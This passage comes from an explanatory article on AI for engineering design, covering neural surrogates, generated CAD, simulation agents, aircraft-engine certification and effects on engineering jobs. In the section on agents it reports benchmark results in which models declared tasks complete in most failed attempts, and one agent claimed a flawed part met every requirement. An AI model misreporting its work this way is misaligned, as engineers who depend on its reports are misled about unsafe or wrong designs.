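Huang and Stuart trained their network on 4,000 cars from DrivAerNet++, a public collection of simulations. Its average error in surface pressure on other cars from the collection was between 12.0% and 13.5%, depending on how many surface points it used. The OpenFOAM run that took 132 core-hours had about the same error, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because OpenFOAM's error is relative to a longer run of the same program and the network's to the simulations in the collection. Other published errors on these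 cars are also around 10%.

Networks do better on DrivAerML, a smaller collection of about 500 more detailed simulations, but the reported errors vary. *RETO* (2026) gives Transolver an error of 11.6% in surface pressure on it. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) found 4.2% with an already trained Transolver in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*. Different training recipes and test cars probably account for the gap. Knowing only the architecture and the data set is not enough to predict the error.

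Engineers often want the total drag more than the pressure at each point, and errors at different points partly cancel in the total. After Nerrise and colleagues adapted a network called GeoTransolver to a new kind of vehicle, its pressure error, averaged over the old and new vehicles, was 18%, while its drag error was 6%. The errors don't always cancel, though. For another network, DoMINO, starting from earlier training instead of from scratch improved its predictions of the fields on a set of SUVs but nearly tripled its drag error.

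In their main experiment, Nerrise and colleagues, who work at Siemens and Stanford, tested surrogates on vehicles unlike those in the training data. Five networks trained on 436 DrivAerML cars had errors of 4% to 28% on similar cars, but 58% to 204% on four other collections. In nine of the twenty combinations of network and collection, the network was less accurate than predicting zero everywhere.

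They then gave each network ten simulations of the new vehicles to learn from, and compared it with an untrained copy that got the same ten. These are the pressure errors for Transolver:

| New vehicles | Before any new training | After ten new simulations | Untrained copy after the same ten | Error on the original cars afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road cars from DrivAerNet++ | 102.0% | 19.7% | 21.5% | 35.0% |
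| SUVs at quarter scale | 73.3% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 41.4% |
| Ahmed bodies (simple rounded blocks) | 104.1% | 16.5% | 13.6% | 27.2% |
| Windsor bodies (square-backed blocks) | 79.4% | 25.5% | 42.7% | 33.3% |

Ten simulations helped a great deal, but the earlier training often didn't. Across all five networks, the earlier training lowered the error in pressure or surface friction in only 17 of 40 comparisons. The new training also made the networks worse at what they could already do. Transolver's error on the original cars rose from 4.2% to at least 27%. Nerrise and colleagues largely fixed this by mixing old simulations into the new training, which brought the 35.0% in the first row down to 9.6% with no loss of accuracy on the new cars.

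The test was hard because the collections also differ in solver, wind speed and turbulence model, and the networks were given none of this information. Part of the failure therefore came from these differences rather than from shape. The SUVs and road cars were closer in shape to the original cars than the blocks were, yet earlier training helped with the SUVs about as rarely as with the blocks. But real customers' simulations would differ in these ways too, since two engine makers rarely set theirs up identically.

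### One model for many kinds of physics

Researchers hope to fix this with foundation models, which learn from many kinds of physics at once and then need only a little extra data for each new task. *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (2025) describes the usual surrogate as built for a specific problem, with performance that drops quickly when boundary conditions, scales or equations change. It reports that training on several kinds of physics helped with others. The idea is that many areas of physics share the same mathematical patterns. Heat spreads through metal in much the way that dye spreads through still water, so a network that has learned one should learn the other more easily.

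The published work closest to the single multiphysics model that Prometheus is said to have shows modest gains so far. *PI-JEPA* (2026) splits a coupled problem into stages, one for each physical process, as many solvers do. It first trains on material data that can be obtained without running a solver. When that data matched the final task, the error was 6% to 14% lower than without this pretraining. *Geometry Meets Physics* (2026) tries something similar for cars and aircraft wings. It assembles random simple shapes and trains the network to predict how their surfaces curve and how far away they are, so that the network learns geometry before it trains on computationally demanding simulations.

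The model still needs data from the new task. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* reports that earlier models covering several kinds of physics all relied on further training for tasks they had not seen. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) warns that when the data for that training is scarce or noisy, the result may look statistically likely but be physically impossible. An engineer would spot fuel flowing out of a sealed pipe but might not notice a pressure that is 15% too low.

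Most published results come from universities and company research teams with far less money than Prometheus. Networks trained on much larger and more varied data might do much better, as language models did, but nobody has yet shown this publicly for engineering simulation.

### Faster than what?

Researchers often claim that surrogates are hundreds or thousands of times faster than solvers. McGreivy and Hakim, two plasma physicists at Princeton, reviewed such claims in fluid mechanics up to April 2023. They found 76 papers that reported beating a standard solver, and judged that 60 of them had compared the network with a weak solver.

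They set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. The coarsest OpenFOAM run above used about 750 times less computing than the reference run, so a comparison that ignores accuracy could mistake a coarser simulation for a faster method. The second rule is to use a solver that is efficient for the problem, since a poor choice can be slower by orders of magnitude.

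McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, which outperformed the neural networks in seven. The original Fourier neural operator still outperformed the solver, but its advantage on one fluid problem shrank from 1,000-fold to 7-fold. The internal benchmarks that Bezos mentioned in June are impossible to judge because he named neither the solver used for comparison nor the accuracy.

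Their review left out simulations that use simplified turbulence models, which are the ones car makers mostly run, and it covered no solid mechanics. It is also more than three years out of date, and the networks have changed a lot since then.

Later tests at equal accuracy produced better results for the networks, though the speedups were limited. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) reports that its network was about twice as fast as a solver on the heat equation and four times as fast on a problem in which a flow carries something along. Huang and Stuart found larger gains. On a swirling two-dimensional flow, their network was about ten times faster than a good solver on the same type of hardware. The two did roughly the same amount of arithmetic, but the solver had to take many short time steps in sequence, while the network covered the same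 period in one. On a problem about liquid seeping through rock, the network was only slightly faster on an ordinary processor but about ten times faster on a GPU, which suits neural network calculations.

These advantages held only for rough or moderately accurate answers. On the seepage problem, going from 1,000 to 8,000 training examples reduced the error from 0.92% to 0.49%. At that rate, halving it again would take about ten times as many examples. Larger networks barely helped, whereas the solver could go well below that error just by using a finer grid. Huang and Stuart also left out the work of training the network and preparing the mesh. Leaving out training favours the network. Leaving out mesh preparation probably favours the solver, because a full airflow simulation needs a mesh of the air around the car, while the network needs only points on the car's surface.

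*Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) reports much larger speed-ups, of 1,000 to 10,000 times, but it compared a solver running on a single processor core with a network running on a GPU. Some researchers remain sceptical of the whole approach. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) found that a conventional scheme with a few coefficients fitted to the same data handled new cases better than a Fourier neural operator.

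A team can use a neural network and a conventional solver together. In *NOWS* (2025), a neural operator makes a first guess and a conventional solver improves it until it meets the required accuracy. A good guess saves the solver many rounds of correction. If the guess is bad, the solver takes longer but still reaches the required accuracy. The speed-up is smaller than with a surrogate alone, but the accuracy is probably worth the lost speed for a part that a regulator has to approve.

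### Errors that build up over time

The car surrogates predict only one average flow. Many engineering problems involve changes over time, such as a valve slamming shut or a battery overheating. For these, a surrogate often predicts a short step ahead, uses that prediction as the new starting point, and repeats.

Each step then adds a new error to the earlier ones. If every step adds 1% and the earlier errors stay the same size, the total after 30 steps is 30%. If the flow also increases existing errors by 10% at each step, the total exceeds 160%, which makes the prediction useless.

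Huang and Stuart measured how the error builds up in the swirling flow, training their network on 200 simulations and then running it for 30 steps from a single starting state. The error grew at a roughly steady rate at first and much faster later, probably because the network's small mistakes led it to states unlike any in its training data, where its next prediction was even worse. Training it to predict two or three steps in a row, with its own slightly wrong output as input, reduced the error but did not stop it growing, so the network's accuracy over one step was a poor guide to its accuracy over 30.

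Solvers also accumulate errors, but an engineer can reduce them predictably by using smaller cells and shorter time steps. Neither a solver nor a surrogate can predict the individual eddies in a turbulent flow indefinitely, because even the smallest difference at the start eventually changes all of them. Engineers often need only the average force on a part or the range of its vibrations. A surrogate can still predict these correctly when it gets the individual eddies wrong, but a team would have to test for that separately.

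For the fuel valve, a surrogate could predict the steady flow through the open valve in one step, and an engineer could check a few of its answers with a solver. The half second in which the valve closes is harder to predict, because the shape of the passage, the pressure and the force on the disc all change together. A network could also learn to predict only the peak pressure, directly from the design. That avoids the build-up of errors from step to step, but if the answer looks wrong, the engineer has no sequence of events to inspect.

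## From predicting physics to designing a part, and the data this needs

A surrogate can predict how a given fuel valve will perform, but someone still has to design the valve. A system that does this must also produce a shape engineers can edit, search for better versions, stay within what a factory can make, and operate the software involved. It needs examples to learn from, and manufacturers publish very few.

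### Shapes that engineers can edit

To machine a part, engineers need a CAD model, not just the convincing picture an image generator can draw. A CAD model usually records both the shape and the steps that produced it. A language model can produce a CAD model by writing a short program. For a valve housing, the program might draw a 60 mm circle, extend it into a cylinder, cut a 30 mm passage through it and add four bolt holes. CAD software runs the program and builds the solid. If an engineer later widens the passage to 34 mm, the software rebuilds everything that depends on it.

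Many generated programs don't run, and many that do run build the wrong part. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight language models on 300 parts, giving each model a written brief and images, with one try per part. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and only 432 of those met the stated requirements, such as the dimensions and the number of holes. Other faults appeared only when a dimension changed. In one flange, changing the outer radius also wrongly changed the circle of bolt holes and the base of a cone. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the correct part.

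The models were much better at editing an existing CAD model, succeeding 59% to 72% of the time. They got 247 of 248 edits right on parts with the simplest construction history, but only 40% to 46% where the history involved joins, cuts or several bodies, as a valve housing's does.

Most of these models date from 2025, and they could not correct their mistakes. *CADSmith* (2026) measured each part a model built, including its volume and outer dimensions, and fed the measurements back so the model could revise its program. On 100 test prompts, the median overlap with the intended shape rose from 81% to 96%. However, a part with 96% overlap can still lack a bolt hole.

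### Searching for a better valve

Inverse design starts from the wanted performance and searches for a shape that gives it. If z stands for the valve's dimensions, the task might be:

minimise pressure loss(z), with mass(z) ≤ 1 kg, stress(z) ≤ the metal's limit and wall thickness(z) ≥ 3 mm

A neural network gives the optimiser, the program that does the searching, a faster method than trying dimensions at random. A computer can work backwards through the network to find how much the predicted pressure loss would change with each dimension. The optimiser then changes all the dimensions slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats the process. With an ordinary solver, finding the effects of 20 dimensions by changing one at a time takes 21 simulations per step. Some solvers can compute these effects directly, but they still have to run a full simulation first.

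Suppose the valve may lose no more than 8 kilopascals (kPa) of pressure and the first design loses 10. The optimiser adjusts the width of the passage, the curve of the inlet and the thickness of the wall. After a few hundred tries, in a minute or so, it finds a shape for which the surrogate predicts a loss of 7.4 kPa. An engineer runs the solver on that shape overnight and gets 8.6, which is over the limit. The team adds this result to the training data, along with simulations of a dozen similar shapes, trains the surrogate a little more and restarts the search. This time the surrogate predicts 7.7 kPa and the solver gives 7.9, so the team can build a prototype. These figures are invented, but published systems work in much the same way.

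*CANTO* (2026), for example, searches for low-drag versions of Ahmed bodies, the rounded blocks that aerodynamicists use as simplified cars. Its surrogate learned from 400 simulations. The optimiser starts from the best existing shape that satisfies the constraints and follows the network's gradients, which are the effects of each dimension described above. Each optimised shape then goes through a full OpenFOAM simulation with about 22 million cells and 133,333 time steps.

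An optimiser that considers only pressure and weight can easily produce a curved passage that no drill could make, so the team must also include manufacturing limits as constraints. The simplest are geometric. Singh and colleagues required walls at least 1 mm thick, and holes at least 2 mm wide and no deeper than eight times their width. They described these as general screens and did not claim that a factory could make every part that passed.

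The limits on a part's shape depend on how it is made. A cast housing may need slightly tapered sides so that the pattern comes out of the mould cleanly, while a machined one needs room for the cutting tool. Bajaj told CNBC that engineers need better ways to make designs that are manufacturable "from the beginning". To produce such designs, the system has to know the rules of each process, some of which a supplier may never have written down.

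### How the search finds the surrogate's mistakes

The first prediction in the valve example was too optimistic. This usually happens when an optimiser relies on a surrogate, even if the surrogate's errors are purely random.

Suppose 1,000 candidate valves all lose exactly 10 kPa of pressure, and the surrogate's errors are independent and typically about 5%. The lowest prediction will be about 16% too low, at 8.4 kPa, and the optimiser will pick that valve although it is no better than the others. If the valves' true losses also vary, typically by 5%, the search does find a better valve. Its predicted improvement will be about 23%, but on average only half of that is real.

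A surrogate's errors are seldom purely random. They are usually largest on unfamiliar shapes, and an optimiser keeps changing the shape as long as the prediction improves, so it can end up with a valve that no simulation in the training data resembles. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), for example, an optimiser designing a wing section for a short landing exploited the network's errors, and the network's confidence in the result fell to nearly zero. Requiring a minimum confidence prevented this, but such a limit depends on the confidence estimate being right, and that estimate also comes from a network.

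Solver checks are more dependable because they don't rely on the network's own confidence estimates. They work best during the search, when the surrogate can still be corrected. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026), the system detected that a car was unlike those in its database and had the solver simulate 150 variations of it. It used 120 of them to retrain the surrogate and the other 30 to check it. Solver runs during the search for lower drag then confirmed the downward trend.

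A team can also choose better training shapes at the start. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) used a generative network to propose wing sections around the original design. A surrogate trained on them stayed accurate throughout the search, accounting for about 96% of the variation in the solver's results. The test was easy because it covered a small range of shapes and ignored the air's viscosity.

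In *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) went further and used the surrogate only for a solver's starting guess. They tested this on unfamiliar wing sections from real optimisation runs, the shapes that cause trouble. Each round of the search ran 15.5 times faster than with the solver alone, and the optimiser has much less opportunity to exploit errors than with a surrogate alone.

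Checking a design with the solver doesn't help if the solver is wrong about friction in the passage. The optimiser can exploit that error too, and the team won't find out until it tests a prototype.

### Agents that run engineering software

Someone has to set up these simulations, move files between programs and decide what to do when a run fails. An AI agent can do this by planning the steps, running each program and reading the result before choosing the next step.

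It also has to notice when the requirements are unclear. The fuel valve must "still seal" after 50,000 openings, but that doesn't specify how much leakage is acceptable, and a wrong guess could waste the whole search. 宇航猿 reported that Prometheus's system asks the engineer when the intent is unclear, and that it could ask in a test with a Mars helicopter. Published tests provide little evidence about this skill. In the largest one, experts checked each task for ambiguity before using it, so the agents seldom had a reason to ask.

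That test comes from *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 26 engineering programs and checks the finished files for correct geometry, connections and physical results. Seven models attempted 306 tasks. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) gave general coding agents such as Claude Code a short description of a simulation to set up and run. *PDE-Agents* (2026) describes a team of agents built specifically to simulate stress, heat and similar effects.

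| Study | Task | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Write a CAD program for a part in one try | 18%, all models | Valid solid that meets the requirements |
| Gao and colleagues | Work in one given program | 50%, best model | Finished files pass every check |
| Gao and colleagues | Carry a design through several programs | 4%, all models | Files pass every check, including at intermediate stages |
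| Shi and Zhang | Run one of 110 fluid simulations | 96%, best model | Result close to a reference solution |
| Shi and Zhang | Solve one of 15 problems in COMSOL, a multiphysics program | 33%, best models | Answer within 10% |
| *PDE-Agents* | Run a simulation | 98% | Run completes |

The highest figure uses the weakest definition of success. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) points out that a simulation can finish without an error message and still have the wrong material in one region, and that an agent repairing one part of a setup can break another that was working. Shi and Zhang found that success rates differed by about 20 percentage points depending on whether they checked that a simulation had run properly or compared its results with a reference.

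Agents also tend to report success too early. In Gao and colleagues' test, the best model, Claude Opus 5, declared the task complete in 74% of its failed attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 87%. One agent cut a tiny fluid channel from the wrong face of a part, then reported that the design met every requirement. An experienced engineer reviewing the design might catch that at a glance.

Moving designs between programs caused even more trouble. One drawing lost its scale when an agent imported it into another program. On four design problems, all 28 attempts failed when agents had to use a prescribed series of programs. When they could choose their own software and only the final design counted, 13 of 28 succeeded. This is a good argument for a single system that handles geometry and physics together, which Prometheus is reportedly building. Customers will still have to exchange files with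 suppliers that use other software.

All seven models also did worse with a mouse and keyboard than with typed commands. Ace, the agent Prometheus acquired with General Agents, used a mouse and keyboard, so its approach would be most useful for engineering programs that don't accept scripts.

The hardest tasks were close to what Prometheus wants to automate. When agents had to improve a design under constraints, 73% of attempts scored zero and only 9 of 231 earned full marks. No model solved more than 2 of the 16 tasks in manufacturing software, which prepares designs for production machines. The models were from the summer of 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better. But the weakness in manufacturing is probably due partly to a shortage of training examples.

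### Where the examples come from

Companies that train language models could start with the public internet, but it has very little on how to make a precision valve or an aircraft engine. Prometheus generates much of its data by simulation and also uses test results from the unnamed manufacturers that the founders mentioned to Hoffman. Bajaj told CNBC that staff engineers also teach the company which problems matter and how to judge a solution. Their knowledge may be valuable too, because a solver can compute the stress in a valve but not whether a mechanic can reach its bolts.

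To simulate millions of parts, a company first needs millions of shapes. *Zero-to-CAD* (2026) describes how a language model produced 999,633 editable CAD programs without using any real designs. Software checked each program, and the model tried again if the program failed. The model succeeded on the first attempt 22% of the time and needed 3.3 attempts on average. The parts had an average of 46 faces, close to the average of 51 in ABC, a large public collection of CAD models. But the model struggled to detect when two features ran into each other, which a person would see immediately in a picture.

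A part with a realistic number of faces isn't necessarily useful, since a random bracket with 46 faces may not be able to support anything. *Learning From Design Procedure To Generate CAD Programs for Data Augmentation* (2026) tries to get closer to industrial products by having OpenAI's o3 model generate more free-form, curved shapes and automatically checking that each solid is watertight.

The simulations are likely to cost far more than the shapes. At 20 hours each, the figure used earlier for a surrogate's training runs, a million simulations would occupy about 2,300 machines for a year. That assumes one operating condition per part and one kind of physics. A company that wants to simulate heat, stress and fluid flow at several temperatures could easily need ten times as much computing.

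### What a simulation leaves out of a casting

At the November conference, Bezos used precision casting as an example of how much manufacturing still depends on experience. A foundry pours molten metal into a mould and lets it solidify. According to 宇航猿, experienced workers then check X-ray images or CT scans of the part for cracks. If they find one, they add insulation to part of the mould so that the metal there cools differently, and cast the part again. They repeat this until the part comes out sound.

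Solvers can simulate how a mould fills and cools, but the result depends on how quickly heat passes from the metal into the mould. That rate varies with the coating, the pouring temperature and small gaps that open as the metal shrinks, and a foundry may not measure any of these. A worker who adds insulation to the mould may know where it should go without being able to explain why, and the foundry's files may show only the final mould.

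The finished part also differs from its CAD model. Suppose the wall of the valve housing should be 4 mm thick but comes out at 3.6 mm in one place. Under the same bending load, the stress there is about 23% higher. A small pore near the surface could raise the stress further and start a crack. A surrogate trained on perfect shapes has no examples of thin spots or pores to learn from.

Prometheus could simulate housings with thin walls and pores as well. For realistic simulations, it would need to know how often these defects occur, where, and how large they are, all of which vary by foundry. A random guess might make every design too heavy, because the optimiser would compensate for defects that the foundry never produces. Thousands of scans from a real production line would provide this information, with scans of scrapped parts being the most useful. Partners, or manufacturers bought by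 the planned holding company, could supply them.

### Correcting a simulation with real tests

Physical tests are too slow and expensive to replace a million simulations, but a few can correct what the simulations taught the network. Engineers often describe a measurement like this:

measured result = simulated result(design, uncertain settings) + bias(design) + measurement noise

The team first adjusts the uncertain settings, such as surface roughness, within a plausible range until the simulations match the tests as closely as possible. Any remaining systematic difference is the bias, which a small second model can learn to predict.

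For example, the solver predicted a pressure loss of 7.9 kPa for the improved valve, just under the limit of 8. Suppose the team had already tested a dozen similar valves, and each lost 5% to 9% more pressure than the solver predicted, and 7% more on average. The corrected prediction is about 8.5 kPa, which is over the limit, so the team can go back to the design before it pays for another prototype. It can also retrain the surrogate on the corrected results, so that the optimiser stops selecting valves that meet the limit only in the solver's predictions.

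The correction may fit the test results but be based on the wrong cause. If the extra loss comes from a burr that one machine leaves at the edge of the passage, the team can still match the results by assuming a rougher surface everywhere. The prediction will then be wrong for a valve from another machine. Measuring the surface directly, or testing valves from both machines, would reveal the mistake. The team would learn more from such tests than from another dozen on the same kind of valve.

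Rare failures are harder to learn about. If one seal in a hundred fails early, there is a 90% chance that ten prototypes will show no failure. Simulation can't reveal the problem either unless engineers already know what causes it. They usually learn about such problems from years of production and returned parts, so an established valve maker has information that a new company can't generate quickly, however much computing power it buys.

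### Whether reading is enough

Bezos uses the difference between reading and doing to explain why Prometheus needs its own kind of model. He told CNBC that after reading a thousand books on gymnastics he would still be a bad gymnast. According to 宇航猿, he said in November that if you locked six great physicists, including Newton, Einstein and Maxwell, in a room and asked them to build a toaster oven, they would probably have no idea how. Bajaj similarly says that people don't build bridges or jet engines through words, because the work is about shapes, assemblies and forces.

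Words can describe shapes better than this suggests, since a shape can be written as a CAD program, which is text. But the mistakes language models make with CAD support Bajaj's point. The models cut from the wrong face or let features collide, which are errors of spatial understanding more than of syntax.

A language model connected to a solver can set up a simulation, check what went wrong and try again. Shi and Zhang measured the benefit of this on their 110 fluid problems. When the agent could run the simulation tools only twice per problem, usually just enough to build the mesh and start the solver, it solved 72%. With up to ten runs, it solved 96%, without needing a new kind of neural network.

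Requiring the same agent to read the relevant software tutorial first also raised the share of problems it solved, from 81% without tutorials to 96%, the largest gain from any single addition in the study. The test favoured using tutorials, because the problems were adapted from the official ones. On 45 simulations in another program, tutorials raised the number solved only from 22 to 25.

These results support Bezos's claim that reading alone is not enough. They give much weaker support to the idea that engineering needs a model trained mainly on physics data, since a language model can practice with ordinary solvers. The best argument for Prometheus's approach is speed. Ten attempts at a 20-hour simulation would take an agent more than a week, and with an accurate surrogate it could make thousands of attempts in that time.

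Simulated data has a similar problem to the gymnast's, because a solver is mostly written knowledge, in the form of textbook equations turned into code, plus measured properties of materials. A network trained on its results can learn to work out very quickly what those equations imply, but it learns nothing about a foundry that the equations leave out. The six physicists could probably calculate how hot a toaster's wire gets, but they would have more trouble finding an alloy that lasts ten thousand uses and a cheap way to bend the case. For that kind of knowledge, Prometheus depends on its own workshop, its engineers and the partners it won't name.

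## Shorter development times and engineers' jobs

In June 2026 Bezos told Axios that Prometheus's tools should make the loop from an idea to a manufactured product "10 times faster or even more". The same day, David Faber of CNBC asked the founders whether the ten years it takes to develop a jet engine could fall to as little as one. Bajaj said "Absolutely" and Bezos agreed, but neither said when that would happen. Bezos expected change to come piece by piece, with very significant progress over about ten years.

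Jet engines are a hard test of this promise, because so much of the work comes after the first design.

### Where nine years went

GE's Catalyst is a recent engine with published dates. It is a turboprop, a gas turbine that turns a propeller, and it is much smaller than the engines on airliners. GE designed it from scratch instead of adapting an older engine. About 800 engineers from five countries worked on it, according to Norris (2025), in *What’s in a Name?*

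GE Aviation launched the programme in 2015. It had completed the initial design by October 2017, according to its *Advanced Turboprop engine about to make some noise* (2017), and the engine first ran that December, after what GE Aviation (2017) called two years of effort. The engine first flew in September 2021. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it by the end of February 2025, according to GE Aerospace's *Catalyst Turboprop Engine Achieves FAA Certification* (2025).

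The first column of figures below shows how many years each stage took. The others show what would have happened if some or all of the work had gone faster.

| Stage | Actual | First stage ten times faster | Later stages also twice as fast | Everything ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to first run | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| First run to first flight | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| First flight to certification | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
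| Total | 9.2 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

Making the first stage ten times faster would have saved less than two years. To finish in one year, GE would have had to fit everything after the first run into about ten months. The table also stops at certification, so it leaves out any later work to prepare a factory for volume production.

But engines were running for only a small part of the seven years after the first run. Norris reported that 43 engines ran for a total of 8,000 hours, 3,000 of them in flight. One engine running nonstop would reach that total in 11 months. The rest of the time presumably went on building engines, fitting instruments, taking engines apart, redesigning parts and waiting for new ones, and the pandemic probably added delays. By the first flight, nearly four years after the first run, the programme had completed only four certification tests.

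This leaves Prometheus more room to shorten development than the table suggests. If its predictions were good enough for an engine to pass nearly every test on the first attempt, a manufacturer could build fewer test engines and run more of the tests at the same time. Developing an engine like the Catalyst in four years then seems conceivable, but doing it in one year would require that almost nothing go wrong.

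### What an engine has to survive

American engine makers have to meet the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Part 33* (2023). The rules require tests for vibration, endurance and excessive temperature, and a teardown inspection, in which engineers take the engine apart to look for damage.

In one violent test, the manufacturer makes a fan or compressor blade break off at the engine's maximum permitted speed. The engine must contain the damage for at least 15 seconds without catching fire or breaking its mountings, according to a talk by the FAA's Jay Turnberg, *Use of Structural Dynamic Analysis with 33.94 Compliance Policy* (2012). The rule also requires a test with a turbine blade, but the manufacturer may replace whichever of the two tests causes less imbalance with an analysis it can show is equivalent. For most of the bird tests, the engine must be at full take-off power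 or more before the birds go in, according to eCFR's *§ 33.76 Bird ingestion*.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has similar rules. For hail, its *CS-E Amendment 8* (2025) specifies one 25 mm and one 50 mm hailstone for every 0.0968 square metres of a larger engine's inlet. An engine with a 3-square-metre inlet would therefore have to take in 62 hailstones in rapid succession, half of them aimed at the most critical part of the inlet.

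### How far simulation counts as evidence

Both regulators accept simulation most readily when a new engine closely resembles one that has passed the physical test. Under a 2009 FAA policy, a manufacturer could use analysis for the broken-blade test only on a derivative of a tested engine, and only case by case. The policy may have changed since Turnberg described it. EASA's hail guidance similarly allows analysis for modified engines, but such evidence is "not intended to be used for the certification of new Engines".

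Bezos's example of the same engine with 10% more thrust would count as a modified engine, so simulation could replace more of the testing than it could for a new design. Even then, under EASA's hail guidance, an analysis should stay within 10% of the tested engine on the quantity that determines how hard the hail hits the blades, and manufacturers should not read this as a 10% allowance on thrust.

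Other rules are more flexible. Manufacturers must physically test how an engine idling on the ground handles the common kinds of ice, but EASA lets them use analysis for snow and large freezing drops. It also accepts analysis for ice crystals at altitude, partly because no validated full-scale ground facility can reproduce them.

When a manufacturer relies on a model, it has to show that the model predicts what happens. Turnberg said the manufacturer must make the prediction before the test. Engineers may then improve the model, but the changes should come from physics and not be "tweaks to give better answers". He also said an acceptable engine model is "auditable". Both conditions are difficult for a neural surrogate, whose training is a long series of such tweaks. Prometheus's customers could get around the problem by using surrogates to find a design and a conventional solver to produce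 the evidence. But Turnberg listed the break-up of blades and casings among the things that are difficult to model at all, so even good solvers may not be enough.

European engine rules have recently added physical testing. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/003/R* (2025) describes two new tests. One is an optional endurance test for turbofans, with more hours and more simulated flights than the old test. The other is a compulsory test of the engine's maintenance programme. The tests are meant to find design problems before airlines do.

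The industry calls replacing tests with simulation certification by analysis. It was still a "long-pursued idea" in June 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026). Markus Fischer of DLR, the German aerospace research centre, said a trial on the Airbus A320's wing flaps had worked when the team compared it with existing test results. But he also said that "at the beginning, you have to test more to gain trust". The first manufacturers to use Prometheus's predictions as evidence might therefore spend more on testing than before.

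There has been more progress outside engines. The standards body EUROCAE lists a document dated September 2026, *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL*, intended for cases where piloted simulator sessions replace some or all of the flight tests of a vertical take-off aircraft's handling. In June, the FAA proposed speeding up the certification of large aircraft, but mainly by writing frequently granted exemptions into the rules, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (2026). That would save paperwork, but new engines would still have to be tested by firing hailstones into them.

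Bezos told CNBC in May that AI should be able to grant or refuse a building permit in ten seconds, with reasons. An official deciding on a permit mostly compares drawings with written rules. Much of the evidence needed to approve an engine comes from running it, so reading documents faster would speed up that approval much less.

The tenfold promise is more believable for products that need no such approval. A maker of factory equipment or kitchen appliances can decide for itself how many prototypes to build, and can skip most of them if it trusts the simulation.

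### A hundredth of the labour

Bezos told Hoffman that if something that takes 100 engineers ten years could take ten engineers one year, "you're just going to get way more things built". The work would fall from 1,000 engineer-years to 10. To keep all 100 engineers employed, ten teams of ten would each have to finish a product every year, for a total of 100 products in the decade that used to produce one.

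The promise made to Axios is less drastic. If the same 100 engineers finish a product in one year instead of ten, each product takes a tenth of the labour, and they would stay busy if there were ten times as many products to develop.

A hundredfold increase in engine programmes is hard to imagine. GE called the Catalyst the first clean-sheet turboprop for business and private aircraft in more than 30 years, and a shortage of engineers was hardly what kept its makers from pursuing more designs. If a hundred such programmes each needed 43 test engines, the industry would have to build 4,300 engines for testing alone. The number of smaller products could grow much more easily.

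Lower development costs create demand for more projects, but engineers' pay is only part of those costs. Suppose a product costs $1 billion to develop, of which $400 million goes to engineers and $600 million to prototypes, tests and factory equipment. Cutting the engineering work to a hundredth brings the total down to $604 million. To keep every engineer employed, companies would have to start 100 times as many projects in response to a cost reduction of about 40%, which is very unlikely. If all the other costs also fell to a hundredth, each project would cost $10 million, and companies could employ every engineer by spending the same total as before.

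The founders' optimism about jobs therefore depends on making prototypes and tests cheaper, as their one-year engine does. If they speed up only design, the cheaper part, engineers have more reason to worry about their jobs. But the hundredfold saving would then be unlikely, because people would still have to run the tests and work out why a part failed.

### The founders' case and the case against it

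Bezos and Bajaj both told Axios that success would mean more human engineers, although Axios thought Prometheus looked like both a replacement for engineers and an assistant to them. Bajaj argued that people can imagine far more than they can build, so if building were easier, more people would invent more things. He told CNBC that manufacturing jobs would increase too. Bezos said that 99.9% of people's ideas for useful objects never leave their heads because they are too hard to carry out.

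Hoffman found some support for this in an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that most of AI's contribution to economic growth by 2030 would come from people buying more and better goods, and less from producing existing ones more efficiently. But PwC first published that forecast in 2017, well before anyone could observe generative AI's effect on employment.

Bezos also predicts a general shortage of labour, because he expects AI to make goods so much cheaper that some two-earner families will choose to live on one income and some people will stop working overtime. This could well happen, since people have often taken part of the gains from productivity as free time. But his prediction is about how many people will want to work, and it doesn't imply that companies will want more engineers. An engineer who loses a job to the new tools hasn't chosen to stop working, and cheaper food and housing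 would only partly make up for the lost salary.

When Faber asked whether the rewards would be shared so widely, Bezos said that inventions "can't help but be shared that way" and cited the plough, penicillin and the iPhone. These are good examples of benefits to customers, but they are much less informative about the people whose work an invention replaces.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separate these effects. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also raises demand by lowering prices, and new technology can create tasks that only people can do. The gains in jobs won't necessarily match the losses. Bajaj is counting on the new tasks, whereas Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

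The history of CAD partly supports both sides. When CAD replaced the drawing board, companies needed far fewer draughtsmen to produce and copy drawings, but they kept hiring engineers. An artificial general engineer would take over more of the engineer's own work than CAD did, so the precedent is only mildly reassuring.

### What happened to software engineers

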